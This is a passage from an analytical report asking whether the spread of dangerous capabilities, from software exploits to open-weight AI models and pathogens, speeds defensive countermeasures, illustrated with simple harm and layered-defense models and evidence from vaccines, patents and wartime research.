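# Does the Spread of Dangerous Capability Speed Up the Defenses Against It?

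## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from a few holders to many. Firearms diffused centuries ago, programs for breaking into computers diffused in the 1990s, and AI models that can help write such programs are diffusing now. People who study security disagree about what happens when a dangerous capability diffuses. A common worry is that more holders will mean more attacks. But many computer security researchers have long argued that more holders also means better protection, because few people will pay to defend against something almost nobody can do. The answer affects decisions such as whether a researcher should publish a flaw in a widely used program, or whether a company should let anyone download its AI model.

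A countermeasure is anything that prevents, reduces or repairs the harm, such as a mask, a vaccine or a rule about who may buy a chemical. In software, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working program that uses one. The usual countermeasure is a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only the people who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone knows of or uses before the maker has issued a fix. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) explains that the name refers to the number of days the maker has known about the problem. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall the copies.

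A vaccine platform is a reusable way of making vaccines in which only the part specific to the disease changes. Messenger RNA is the best-known example. In DNA synthesis screening, makers of synthetic DNA check what customers order and who the customers are.

### Why spreading a threat might help

The case for diffusion starts with the neglect of defense. Defense costs money now and helps only if an attack comes, so people who think an attack unlikely put it off. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe many ordinary companies this way. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and they suggest that managers do not expect to be attacked. They add that this gamble is not unreasonable for now, because skilled attackers are scarce and have more weak targets than they have time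 for. Anything that multiplies the number of attackers would make delay a bad gamble.

Sometimes the party who could fix a danger is not the one who would suffer from it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier used this point to argue for publishing software flaws in full in his 2007 essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He wrote that vulnerabilities are "largely an externality" to a software company, meaning that they mostly harm its users. Companies ignored researchers who reported flaws privately, and some threatened to sue. When researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, companies called it theoretical. By Schneier's account, companies began fixing flaws only when researchers published everything. He admits that full disclosure also informs attackers, but thinks the benefit of getting flaws fixed usually outweighs that risk.

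The claim, generalized from software, is roughly that defenders underinvest while only a few people have a dangerous capability, and that this changes once many people have it. People who had been ignoring the threat become frightened, and frightened people and governments pay for research. Researchers get working specimens to study. Whoever owns the weak point fixes it because delay has become embarrassing or expensive.

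Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a current version of the claim in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They point to automated tools that find vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Anyone has been able to download these tools for years, and they became core tools of defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than intruders do. Alarm hardly matters in this example because attackers and defenders use the same program, so when it spreads, both sides get it. That is a much easier case for diffusion than one where defenders must invent something new.

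### Why it might not

The main reply is that attackers can move faster than defenders. Someone who gets hold of a dangerous capability may be able to use it that day. A defender has to notice the danger, find money, devise a countermeasure, test it, make enough of it and then get people to adopt it, which can take years. Defenders are also slower to adopt finished tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the lack of standard quality-assurance methods makes it hard for them to adopt AI tools in critical sectors, where reliability is essential. Attackers don't face this delay because they can tolerate a tool that fails half the time.

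Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They write that when malicious programs first began to spread by themselves across the internet, the balance between attackers and defenders was briefly "completely upset", and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Murphy and Stone think a wave of AI-assisted attacks may push neglectful companies to spend more on defense, but probably only after substantial damage. Both supporters and opponents of diffusion can cite this forecast, since spending on defense would rise but the damage would come first.

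Who gains from the spread also matters. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observe that publishing a dangerous finding most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the finding but not to have made it themselves. A small criminal group may gain a great deal from a finding that adds nothing to what a large state's intelligence service may already have. How much harm the group can then do depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy attack is compared with defense for a given kind of conflict and given parties.

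The worry is sharpest in biology, where the first incident that defenders learn from could be catastrophic. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to start a pandemic single-handedly. He wanted to delay that while societies built ways to detect new pathogens and prevent nearly all infections. Some writers on AI also want defenses built before a capability spreads, but don't expect the delay to last. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), for example, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

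A more basic objection is that alarm can't speed up a defense that is impossible to build. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with common materials. After a few cities were destroyed, political will would be enormous and nobody would underinvest in a response. In his account, the effort would go into confiscating the materials and watching everybody, because no technology could stop the explosions. The claim about diffusion assumes that a countermeasure could be developed if someone funded it.

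### Discovery, demonstration, publication, diffusion, use

Both sides say "once the threat got out", but they can mean different moments: when someone discovers that a thing is possible, when someone demonstrates that it works, when someone publishes the knowledge, when the capability has spread so that many people could do it, or when someone uses it to do harm. These moments may be far apart or come in a different order.

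A dangerous capability can be used years before it spreads, as the history of nuclear weapons that Bostrom recounts shows. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and used two the next month, when no other country had one. The Soviet Union exploded its own four years later, and by the time Bostrom wrote, nine states had nuclear weapons. Despite this spread, no state has used one in war since 1945. Any civil defense planning done in response to Hiroshima was therefore a response to an attack by the only country that had the bomb.

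People most often confuse publication with diffusion, and software shows the difference well. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, divide the life of a vulnerability into birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. In scripting, someone automates the exploit so that people with little or no skill can run it. A flaw can therefore be public while fairly few people are able to exploit it. In their three case studies, correction came first, then publicity, then scripting. An argument for publishing flaws therefore doesn't necessarily justify distributing exploits.

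In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) extend the sequence beyond the point of use. For example, an AI system helps a criminal write a deceptive email, the initial harm is the theft of a company's secrets, and the eventual impact might be a rival state's new weapon. Countermeasures can act at each point by making the email harder to send, making it less likely to work, or limiting what the thief can do with the secrets. They define adaptation as reducing harm while "holding fixed" which capabilities exist and how far they spread. This is a sensible way to compare countermeasures, but it sets aside the claim in dispute here, that the amount of adaptation depends on the amount of spread.

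### Invented, produced, in place

Defenses also develop in stages, and a good deal of optimism comes from dating a defense by its earliest stage. *Developing pandemic-busting vaccines in 100 days*, by the vaccine funder CEPI, reports that American government scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine candidate within two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, and that Moderna began human trials 66 days after that publication. If we date the defense by its invention, it arrived in January 2020, before nearly all the deaths, but Britain and the United States didn't begin mass vaccination until December.

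Production was the bottleneck for vaccines in the 2009 influenza pandemic. In a talk on manufacturing medical countermeasures, Daniel Gastfriend called the vaccine effort one of the fastest scale-ups in history up to then. Large-scale distribution still took nine months from the first case, and delivery reached full capacity about three months after the outbreak peaked.

With software, production is trivial because a patch costs almost nothing to copy. The problem is uptake, the share of those at risk who have the countermeasure in place. Arbaugh and his coauthors found that patches were available at least a month before the sites under attack reported intrusions. The sites' operators had not installed them, so the patches' earlier invention did not protect them.

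### Testing a case

If a defense follows the spread of a dangerous capability, we can credit the spread only by estimating what would have happened to attacks and defenses without it, including whether the defense would have come later. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking what defenders already knew. Software is full of hidden flaws, so news of one is very useful to the people who must fix it, but warning defenders is redundant when a technology has one obvious misuse. They also suggest asking what attackers would have known anyway. Attackers might have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from each other, in which case the spread added less harm than it seems.

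A comparable threat that stayed in few hands and attracted little defensive work would support the claim, as would budget papers in which officials name the spread as their reason for spending. A defensive research program that was running before the capability spread counts against it. So does a defense that grew out of the same scientific advance as the weapon, since the two would have appeared at about the same time anyway.

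Even a defense that arrives early may have nothing to do with the spread of the capability. Murphy and Stone report that neglectful companies tend to raise their security spending dramatically after a successful attack on them, and one skilled intruder can carry out such an attack while nobody else holds the capability. Natural outbreaks prompt vaccine work without any attacker. Governments also fund research for reasons unrelated to how many people hold a weapon. If spread drives defensive effort, that effort should rise with the number of holders, even in years without a shock, whereas a single shock should cause a jump in effort followed by a decline.

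For software, a subtler rival explanation is that the threat of disclosure, rather than disclosure itself, forces companies to fix security problems. Schneier wrote in 2006 that only full disclosure forced them to do so. *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), a reply on the blog Shostack + Friends, objected that the threat did. Schneier's essay of the following year partly answers this objection. By then the normal procedure was what is now called coordinated disclosure, in which those who can fix a flaw are told first and the public later, usually after a fixed period. Schneier thought it a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". If he is right, a credible prospect of spread can produce the fix before the spread happens, with far fewer attacks. This supports being able to publish flaws and being known to do so, but it falls far short of supporting wide possession of working exploits.

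A separate question is whether the defense was timely, meaning that it reached most of those at risk before most of the avoidable harm had happened. If alarm cuts the development of a vaccine from twelve years to six, but the epidemic lasts two, diffusion has sped up the defense without helping the people who caught the disease. The 2009 influenza vaccine is weak evidence for the claim because the threat was natural and the doses came late, but it is still evidence about how fast factories can work.

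A defense can be early, timely and caused by the spread of a capability, and that spread may still have taken more lives than it saved. Comparing the two requires numbers, and formal models exist for doing so. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents one for the release of AI models, which allows for the possibility that holding a model back delays defenders more than the adversaries it targets. Low losses are also hard to interpret, because they can mean either that a defense works or that people have given up doing whatever exposed them to attack.

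### The threats that nobody mastered

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate societal adaptation with road collisions involving pedestrians and the number of smokers in the United Kingdom, both of which rose and later fell. These cases are fine as illustrations, but a list of successes cannot show how often adaptation works, because it leaves out the failures. If ten dangerous capabilities spread and societies eventually developed good defenses against four, a historian who starts from the defenses will find only those four, and it will seem that protection always follows the spread of a threat.

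Shevlane and Dafoe list several threats that lacked a satisfactory defense: HIV, which had no vaccine when they wrote; nuclear weapons, against which no protection is adequate; and a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003, for which the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Bostrom argues more generally that a period of vulnerability ends only when protection becomes reasonably affordable or the dangerous capability is lost, and that neither has to happen.

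He also points to a stronger selection effect, which is that a civilization destroyed by its own invention would leave nobody to add it to the data. As far as he can tell, no civilization has yet been destroyed this way, and he attributes this to luck: "We have just been lucky." Someone who doubts that luck is the full explanation can still accept the statistical point.

The record may also leave out some of the most effective defenses, because an attack that they prevented leaves historians little to find. The remedy for both problems is to choose cases by the threat and how it spread, before looking at the outcomes.

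Several fields have records good enough to test the claim. Research budgets show whether and when money follows a threat. Military medicine has casualty figures from many wars, and the history of weapons shows when new weapons and the protections against them appeared. Software has unusually exact dates for disclosures, patches and intrusions. Biology has few deliberate attacks to study, so the evidence comes more from disputes over publishing dangerous research and from vaccine platforms, which scientists can build before they know what the next disease will be. AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats have the shortest record, and the models behind them are still changing from month to month.

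## When a faster defense outweighs more attacks

Whether an earlier defense makes up for extra attacks is partly a matter of arithmetic. The simple model below is an illustration created for this report, and its numbers don't describe any real threat.

### Counting the harm

Let a be the number of attacks per month and h the harm that each one does. T is the number of months until someone has developed a defense, and u is the average further delay before a target has it in place. Expected harm is then:

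H = a × h × (T + u)

The sum T + u is how long the average target goes unprotected.

Suppose a dangerous capability stays with a few people, who carry out two attacks a month. Few others worry about it, so the defense takes 24 months to develop and another six to reach the average target. If each attack does one unit of harm, total harm is 2 × (24 + 6) = 60. Now suppose the capability spreads and attacks rise to ten a month. Alarm cuts development to six months, but the defense still takes another six to reach the average target. Total harm is then 10 × (6 + 6) = 120, twice as much as before, even though the defense was developed in a quarter of the time.

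Part of the trouble is that alarm shortened only one of the two delays. The average target went unprotected for 12 months instead of 30, which is an improvement of 2.5 times rather than four. Diffusion reduces harm only if attacks grow by less than the factor by which T + u shrinks:

(attacks after ÷ attacks before) < (T + u before ÷ T + u after)

With these delays the break-even is five attacks a month. A few variations show how much depends on each number.

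| Case | Attacks per month | T | u | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability stays in a few hands | 2 | 24 | 6 | 60 |
| Capability spreads | 10 | 6 | 6 | 120 |
| It spreads, and a defense exists at once | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| It spreads, and uptake takes one month | 10 | 6 | 1 | 70 |
| It spreads, but attacks only double | 4 | 6 | 6 | 48 |

Even an instant defense merely brings harm back to where it started, because targets still take six months to adopt it.

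The model is biased against diffusion in at least two ways. The first is that attacks jump to ten a month on the first day, whereas real capabilities take time to spread. If attacks climbed steadily from two to ten a month over two years, and every target had the defense after 12 months, there would be 48 attacks in total, fewer than with no diffusion. This is the arithmetic behind Toner's adaptation buffer. It works only if people become alarmed early in the climb, and they may well take longer to do so when a capability spreads gradually.

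The model also assumes that newcomers' attacks are as harmful as those of the original attackers. If the eight extra attacks each month do less than three-eighths as much harm as the original two, diffusion reduces total harm.

In another respect, the model underestimates harm. It assumes that attacks on protected targets are wasted, but criminals who can tell which companies lack the defense will attack those instead. Harm then continues at nearly the full rate until the last companies adopt the defense.

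The stragglers may also face the most attackers, since people who hear that an attack works tend to copy it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models software flaws that wait in a queue for patches. In one version, each active attacker draws in others. The expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the attacker population grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they work through the queue. In a numerical example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and patching at 0.20 after allowing for new arrivals, and the average flaw is attacked 34 times. Doubling the capabilities of both sides raises patching to 1.20, but attackers then grow at 0.55 while discovery reaches only 0.50. The expected number of attacks per flaw is then no longer finite, because a few flaws go undiscovered for a very long time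 while attackers multiply.

That result is fragile because it depends on holding fixed the rate at which attackers finish with a flaw and leave. If that rate doubled too, attackers would grow at 0.30 and the average would stay finite. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses a simpler model, in which making both sides four times faster leaves the long-run number of open flaws unchanged, while speeding up only the attackers raises it substantially. So even if AI helps both sides equally, the outcome depends largely on which steps it speeds up.

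### When one success is enough

Adding up harm makes sense when victims recover and the world is much the same when the next attack comes. It makes less sense for something like an engineered pandemic, where a single success could be irreversible. The relevant number is then the chance of at least one success. If each of M attacks independently succeeds with probability q, they all fail with probability (1 − q)^M, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^M.

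The worked example had 60 attacks without diffusion and 120 with it. If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success rises from about 45% to about 70%. The break-even point is the same as before, because more attacks in total always mean a higher chance of at least one success. But a defense that arrives halfway through a series of ordinary attacks still protects the later victims, while one that arrives after an irreversible success is too late to prevent the most important harm.

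How much diffusion matters here depends heavily on q. At 10% per attack, disaster is almost certain with or without diffusion. At 0.01%, diffusion doubles the chance of disaster, but only from 0.6% to 1.2%. Diffusion adds the most risk, about 25 percentage points, when q is close to the 1% in the example.

Speeding up a defense also helps less when even a few attacks pose too much risk. If each attack has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, keeping the total risk to 1% means allowing only one attack. At two attacks a month, cutting the time a defense takes from six months to two would still leave time for four attacks. Defenders in this position need something in place beforehand that makes each attack much less likely to succeed.

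### Layers of defense

Defenders usually do that by stacking several imperfect defenses, such as passwords, firewalls and software that watches for unusual behavior, so that an intruder has to beat them all. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) works out how well such layers hold up if AI makes attacks far more numerous and varied.

Suppose there are n defenses and each fails with probability p. If the failures are independent, a single attack beats all of them with probability p^n, which plays the part of q above. The probability L that at least one of N attacks gets through is 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. When L and p^n are both small, this simplifies to a rule for how many attacks it takes to reach a given breach probability:

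N ≈ L ÷ p^n

In one of Lohn's examples, ten defenses keep the chance of a breach by five attackers to 0.1%, even though each defense fails 43% of the time. Every added defense multiplies the number of attacks that the defender can withstand by 1 ÷ 0.43, or about 2.3. Two more would offset the fivefold growth in attacks from the harm model, and 26 in all would withstand more than three million attacks at the same level of risk. Of these models, this one is the most favorable to defenders, because attackers must multiply their attacks to offset each added defense.

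Lohn also considers attackers who learn. Once they beat a defense, it stays beaten until the defender notices them and repairs everything. He imagines 100,000 such attackers facing 15 defenses, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection at every attempt. The chance that even one attacker gets through unnoticed is below 5%. If the defender doubles the number of defenses, that chance drops to around one in a hundred million.

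These figures multiply p by itself, which is valid only if the defenses are independent, meaning that an attacker who has beaten one is no more likely than before to beat the next. Engineers have tested a similar assumption about redundant software for decades, and the evidence has been largely against it. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, compared programs that different people had written separately for the same task. The programs were very reliable individually, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. According to *Towards Identifying and Closing Gaps in Assurance of Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2020), experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others replicated the finding. Using separately written programs still helped, though usually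 much less than engineers had hoped.

Lohn considered this problem in an earlier version of the model, in *Defense in Depth* (2019), which replaced p^n with f^(n−1) × p^n, where f is above one if defenses tend to fail together. If f is 1.5 for the same ten defenses, each failure makes the next one 50% more likely, and the chance of a breach by five attackers rises from 0.1% to about 4%. Adding defenses still works, but absorbing a fivefold growth in attacks takes four more instead of two. Even two more may be a burden, since Lohn notes that each defense can slow systems down, annoy users or cost money.

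A weakness that all the layers share is worse. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, shows that even a small chance of such a common failure can dominate the overall risk. If one attack in a thousand gets past every layer at once, perhaps because they all rely on the same administrator's account, then a thousand independent attacks have at least a 63% chance of causing a breach, however many layers there are.

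AI could make shared weaknesses more common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when similar models write, defend and test software, their failures correlate. It cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve. A company that buys five AI security products built on the same model may therefore get much less protection than five independent products would provide.

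Attackers can resemble each other too, which partly helps the defender. Lohn observes that today's mass attacks by worms and networks of hijacked machines typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. A thousand people who download the same exploit are much less dangerous to a well-defended system than a thousand people who each invent their own, but if the shared exploit works, every one of them can get in. Lohn leaves sharing out of the calculation for attackers who learn, reasoning that they would fear tipping off the defenders, but sharing is often the whole problem when a capability spreads.

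### What happens when both sides invest more

So far the attackers' and defenders' efforts have been fixed numbers. In practice both increase as a threat spreads, and the result can depend on how much each side was already doing. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study this with a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Success could be measured in territory captured or zero-days acquired, and investment in money, soldiers or hours of searching.

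Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how an attacker's prospects change when both sides increase their spending in proportion. Earlier writers often described the offense-defense balance as a single ratio, such as three to one when an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a defender who has spent $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio may not hold as spending grows, so $6 million may not be enough to overcome a defender who has spent $2 million.

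Take a program with N flaws, where each unit of effort finds one flaw at random. An attacker who invests A finds A flaws. The defender finds and removes D of the N, so a share of (N − D) ÷ N remains usable, and the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

F(A, D) = A × (N − D) ÷ N

The formula holds until one side has found every flaw. With ten flaws, the attacker has 0.9 zero-days on average when each side invests one unit, and 2.5 when each invests five. The average then falls to 0.9 at nine units each and zero at ten. Growing investment therefore favors the attacker until each side can find half of the flaws, and then it favors the defender.

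Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute the rise to gaps in the defender's coverage. When neither side has searched much, the two tend to look in different places, so extra effort finds the attacker more flaws that the defender has missed. The fall happens because the number of flaws is finite. A defender who keeps investing eventually covers nearly all of them, and the attacker's extra effort then mostly turns up flaws that no longer work.

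They find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can mass troops at a few points, while a defender who doesn't know where the attack will come has to guard the entire front. In their example, there are ten possible points of attack, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage at a point to break through there. If the armies are equal and each is large enough to fill a quarter of the front to capacity, the attacker can get two-fifths of its force through. Once each army is large enough to fill half the front, none of the attacking force gets through.

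Missile defense probably doesn't fit this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If each interceptor hits half of the time, five of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and fifty of a hundred get past a hundred. More spending on both sides therefore means more missiles hit the ship. To close every gap, the ship would need something like a wall of interceptors across every possible path, but the interceptors would interfere with and destroy each other long before there were that many. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work, so their more hopeful conclusion doesn't carry over to biology unless someone shows that defenders there could cover all the gaps.

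The result does not apply directly to diffusion, because F(A, D) has one attacker and diffusion adds more. In the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, if the defender and a lone attacker find two each, the attacker can expect to hold 1.6 zero-days. Five attackers who search independently and find two flaws each can expect to hold about 5.4 between them. To bring that back down to 1.6, the defender would have to find 7.6 of the ten flaws, nearly four times as many as before. Diffusion can prompt that much extra effort from a large software company, but it is less likely to do so among the neglectful companies that Murphy and Stone describe. Murphy and Stone object to the whole approach because scaling arguments presume that defenders will respond.

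The danger from the five attackers in that example depends on their finding different flaws. If they and the defender tended to find the same ones, the defender would fix more of the flaws the attackers had found. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that automated tools might have this effect, and they now seem to have been right. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, the Linux maintainer Greg KH (2026) reported that different groups were finding the same flaws within the few days it took to merge a fix. Those groups were reporting flaws rather than exploiting them, but there is little reason to think attackers using similar models would find very different ones.

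But overlap helps defenders only if they fix flaws promptly. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the developer Greg Dahlman argues that AI models have made flaws much cheaper to find without making them correspondingly cheaper and quicker to patch. A flaw in real software stays dangerous until users have the patch, whereas in the idealized model it is harmless once both sides know about it.

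Defenders can also gain a capability before attackers do. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) estimates that early access to a powerful flaw-finding model cut the probability of zero-day exploitation in participating companies' software by about 70%, relative to Chinese companies without access. This supports the idea that defenders can fill gaps in their defenses, but it is weak evidence that spreading a capability helps defense, because the developer had deliberately restricted access to the model.

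### What publication changes

None of these models predicts what will happen to attacks or delays in a particular case. For published knowledge, the best guide is the framework in Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 paper, which has two main forerunners. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Open-source programmers think disclosure mostly helps defenders, while armies think it mostly helps the enemy, and Swire argued that each can be right in its own setting. A hidden minefield surprises the enemy once, but hackers can probe a firewall thousands of times with little effort, so secrecy about how the firewall works soon stops helping. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should publish information that terrorists might use, such as weaknesses in nuclear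 power plants. In Shevlane and Dafoe's summary, Shapiro and Siegel's answer depends on how likely the terrorists are to have the information already and how well the government can use openness to get the weaknesses fixed.

Shevlane and Dafoe start with prior possession, meaning what attackers and defenders would have known without publication. Publication adds few attacks if attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, and it does little to shorten T if defenders would have. Shevlane and Dafoe reject one popular version of this argument, that a researcher may as well publish because a rival group soon will. Every group could say the same, so they want researchers to ask which policy they would choose for the whole field.

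A paper that describes a general insight takes more skill to use than working code, so what researchers release affects who can use it. This matters for the three-eighths threshold above, because a defender can tolerate many more attackers if publication mainly brings in clumsy ones. But an easy-to-use tool can make clumsy attackers effective. Knowledge that helps attackers also varies in how much it helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium enrichment centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

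T is finite only if a solution is possible. If one is, publication may shorten T by drawing more people into the search. u then depends on how hard the solution is to spread. The owner of a website can fix it and protect every visitor at once. A change to locks has to be made at each door, and people's habits are even harder to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognize each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but using it widely could mean monitoring calls and flagging innocent ones.

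For this reason they tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that could be misused would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were writing about AI in general, and their prominent examples included fake text and voices. AI that finds software flaws is a more favorable case by their criteria, because a fix usually exists and is easy to copy.

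## How a threat turns into money and research

Under the harm model's assumptions, alarm cuts the time needed to develop a defense from 24 months to six. For that to happen, someone has to pay for the work. Economists call the process induced innovation. The idea goes back to the British economist John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when something producers use becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Higher energy prices, for example, have led to more patents on saving energy.

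*Necessity as the Mother of Invention* (Miao and Popp, 2013) applies similar reasoning to danger. After a disaster, people think another one is more likely and become willing to pay for protection. Companies expect this demand and fund research to meet it. A threat leads to research in this way only if the people it frightens can pay for protection.

### Artificial limbs in two wars

Wars are a good test because they create sudden demand for things that few people needed before. *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation* (Clemens and Rogers, 2023) counts American patents for artificial limbs around the Civil War and the First World War. It compares them with patents for other medical and mechanical devices to account for any general rise in patenting. In the boom years, 1862 to 1866 and 1916 to 1922, limb patents rose to about 2.6 times what the comparison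 would predict. Britain, which stayed out of the American Civil War, had no such boom then but had a large one during the First World War.

Makers of artificial limbs responded quickly to the Civil War, and money explains much of the speed. James Hanger, who lost a leg in the war's first skirmishes, had invented and made an artificial one within six months. American makers sold about $53,000 worth of limbs in 1859, and the Union government then bought an average of $91,000 worth a year for its wounded soldiers. If those purchases came on top of normal sales, the industry's revenue rose about 2.7 times. Patents rose by a slightly larger proportion than revenue, and the number of manufacturers went from five to at least 17. Economists usually find a weaker response when a medical market grows slowly, so Clemens and Rogers suggest that inventors may react more strongly to a crisis. This gives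 some support to the claim that the spread of dangerous capability speeds up defenses.

Inventors also worked on whatever the buyer rewarded. The Union paid $75 for an artificial leg, although one leading manufacturer put his costs at $150, and inventors began to stress low cost and simplicity far more often in their patents. In the First World War, army doctors had more say over which limbs veterans got, and they wanted the men back at work, so inventors designed attachments for welding and woodworking and mentioned comfort less in their patents.

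Clemens and Rogers don't estimate how much all this offset the harm. Medical historians describe both wars as periods of real progress in artificial limbs. But when the government later offered Union veterans a choice between a replacement limb and cash, the overwhelming majority took the cash, which suggests the limbs were still not very good.

### Earthquakes, floods and heat

Miao and Popp looked for the same effect after natural disasters, using patents from up to 30 countries over about 25 years. An extra 1,000 deaths from earthquakes raised a country's patents on quake-resistant buildings by roughly 19% to 24% over about five years. An extra 1,000 deaths from floods raised flood-control patents by 88%, and an extra $1 billion in drought losses raised patents on drought-resistant crops by about 20%.

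Patents on earthquake detection rose almost immediately after a quake, but the effect soon faded. The effect on patents for quake-resistant buildings lasted for years, possibly because governments tighten building codes after a bad earthquake, which gives builders a lasting reason to buy the new technology. Miao and Popp generally found little effect from disasters more than five years old. They also did not measure how many lives or buildings the inventions saved.

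People in a country on a fault line already expect earthquakes. If they judged the risk correctly, another earthquake would not change their expectations much, yet patents still rise after one. This supports the premise that people underinvest in defense beforehand, but it also suggests that knowing about a danger does little to motivate people until it hurts someone. Miao and Popp conclude that private companies are unlikely to develop technology for adapting to climate change until the damage has begun.

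Moscona and Sastry (2022), in *Does Directed Innovation Mitigate Climate Damage?*, tried to measure how much harm new technology prevented. They calculated how much extreme heat each American crop had faced since 1960 and counted the new varieties breeders released. Increased heat led to about 20% more new varieties for the average crop, mostly within the same decade. Patents that mentioned heat, drought or climate change also increased, while other agricultural patents did not. They estimate that innovation prevented about 20% of the loss in farmland value that rising heat would otherwise have caused, plus or minus about five points. They project that it will offset 13% of the damage by 2100. Moscona told the Harvard Gazette, in *Can tech save us from worst of climate change effects?* (2022), that full protection through technology "seems inconsistent with existing data", even in a rich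 country.

The 20% figure may be much too high. Moscona and Sastry estimated a county's access to new technology from the heat its crops had suffered in other counties, because they reasoned that breeders respond to heat. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Problems with Poor Proxies*, objects that this measure is almost identical to the county's own heat. Land that is already too hot to farm loses little more value when it gets hotter, which could produce the same pattern without any innovation. When Fitzgerald measured innovation directly, with the same variety and patent data, the protective effect shrank by at least 99.8% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This criticism mainly concerns whether the new varieties protected farmers, and much less whether breeders shifted their effort.

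Similar evidence comes from the Dust Bowl, the drought and erosion that ruined farms across the Great Plains in the 1930s. Moscona's *Environmental Catastrophe and the Direction of Invention* found that crop research moved strongly and persistently toward the crops the Dust Bowl had hit hardest, and that counties more exposed to the resulting innovation had smaller losses.

But a threat can also push research away from its victims. In Moscona and Sastry's theoretical model, heat attracts research if new technology can substitute for a good climate, as heat-resistant seed does. If the technology works best where the climate is still good, companies may earn more by improving the crops that are doing well and abandoning the rest. A dangerous capability could have a similar effect if people respond by giving up whatever exposes them to attack, since that would shrink the market for protecting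 it.

### Research on government orders

In a war, a government can pay for research without waiting for a market to form. Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, studied the Committee on Medical Research, which the United States created in 1941 to solve the military's medical problems. The committee issued 590 contracts at a total cost of about $400 million in 2024 dollars, according to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025). Gross and Sampat equate that total to the cost of about four hours of American military operations.

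The committee's most famous success was penicillin. At the start of the war, nobody could make enough to treat a single patient, but by the end there was enough for all Allied troops and for civilians. The committee persuaded reluctant companies to take part, passed information between them and paid for clinical trials, while another agency supplied materials and equipment for mass production. In the harm model's terms, the government worked on development (T) and also on uptake (u), which private inventors responding to a market often leave to others.

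Penicillin was not typical of the committee's wartime record, which Gross and Sampat call "mixed" overall. One reason may be that emergency research has little time for new science. In *Crisis Innovation* (2022), they quote the wartime science administrator James Conant, who observed that such research must rely on "the basic knowledge at hand". Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928, so the wartime task was to make it in quantity. A threat that requires a new scientific discovery is harder to meet by spending money quickly.

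Much of the benefit came after the war. Scientific publications grew rapidly in previously neglected subjects that the committee had funded, and the growth lasted at least 25 years. In the 1950s, drug categories the committee had worked on produced one or two more new drugs a year than other categories. New knowledge still took several years to reach doctors' textbooks.

It is hard to say how much harm the program offset during the war itself. NBER reports that American forces had 1.02 deaths from disease for every death from combat injury in the First World War and 0.07 in the Second, and gives the committee part of the credit. That comparison overstates the committee's effect, because the 1918 influenza pandemic killed many soldiers in the first war and combat killed far more Americans in the second.

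Emergency research also takes scientists away from other work. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) lists disruption to the rest of the research system among the main tradeoffs governments face in a crisis.

### Why the response is often too small

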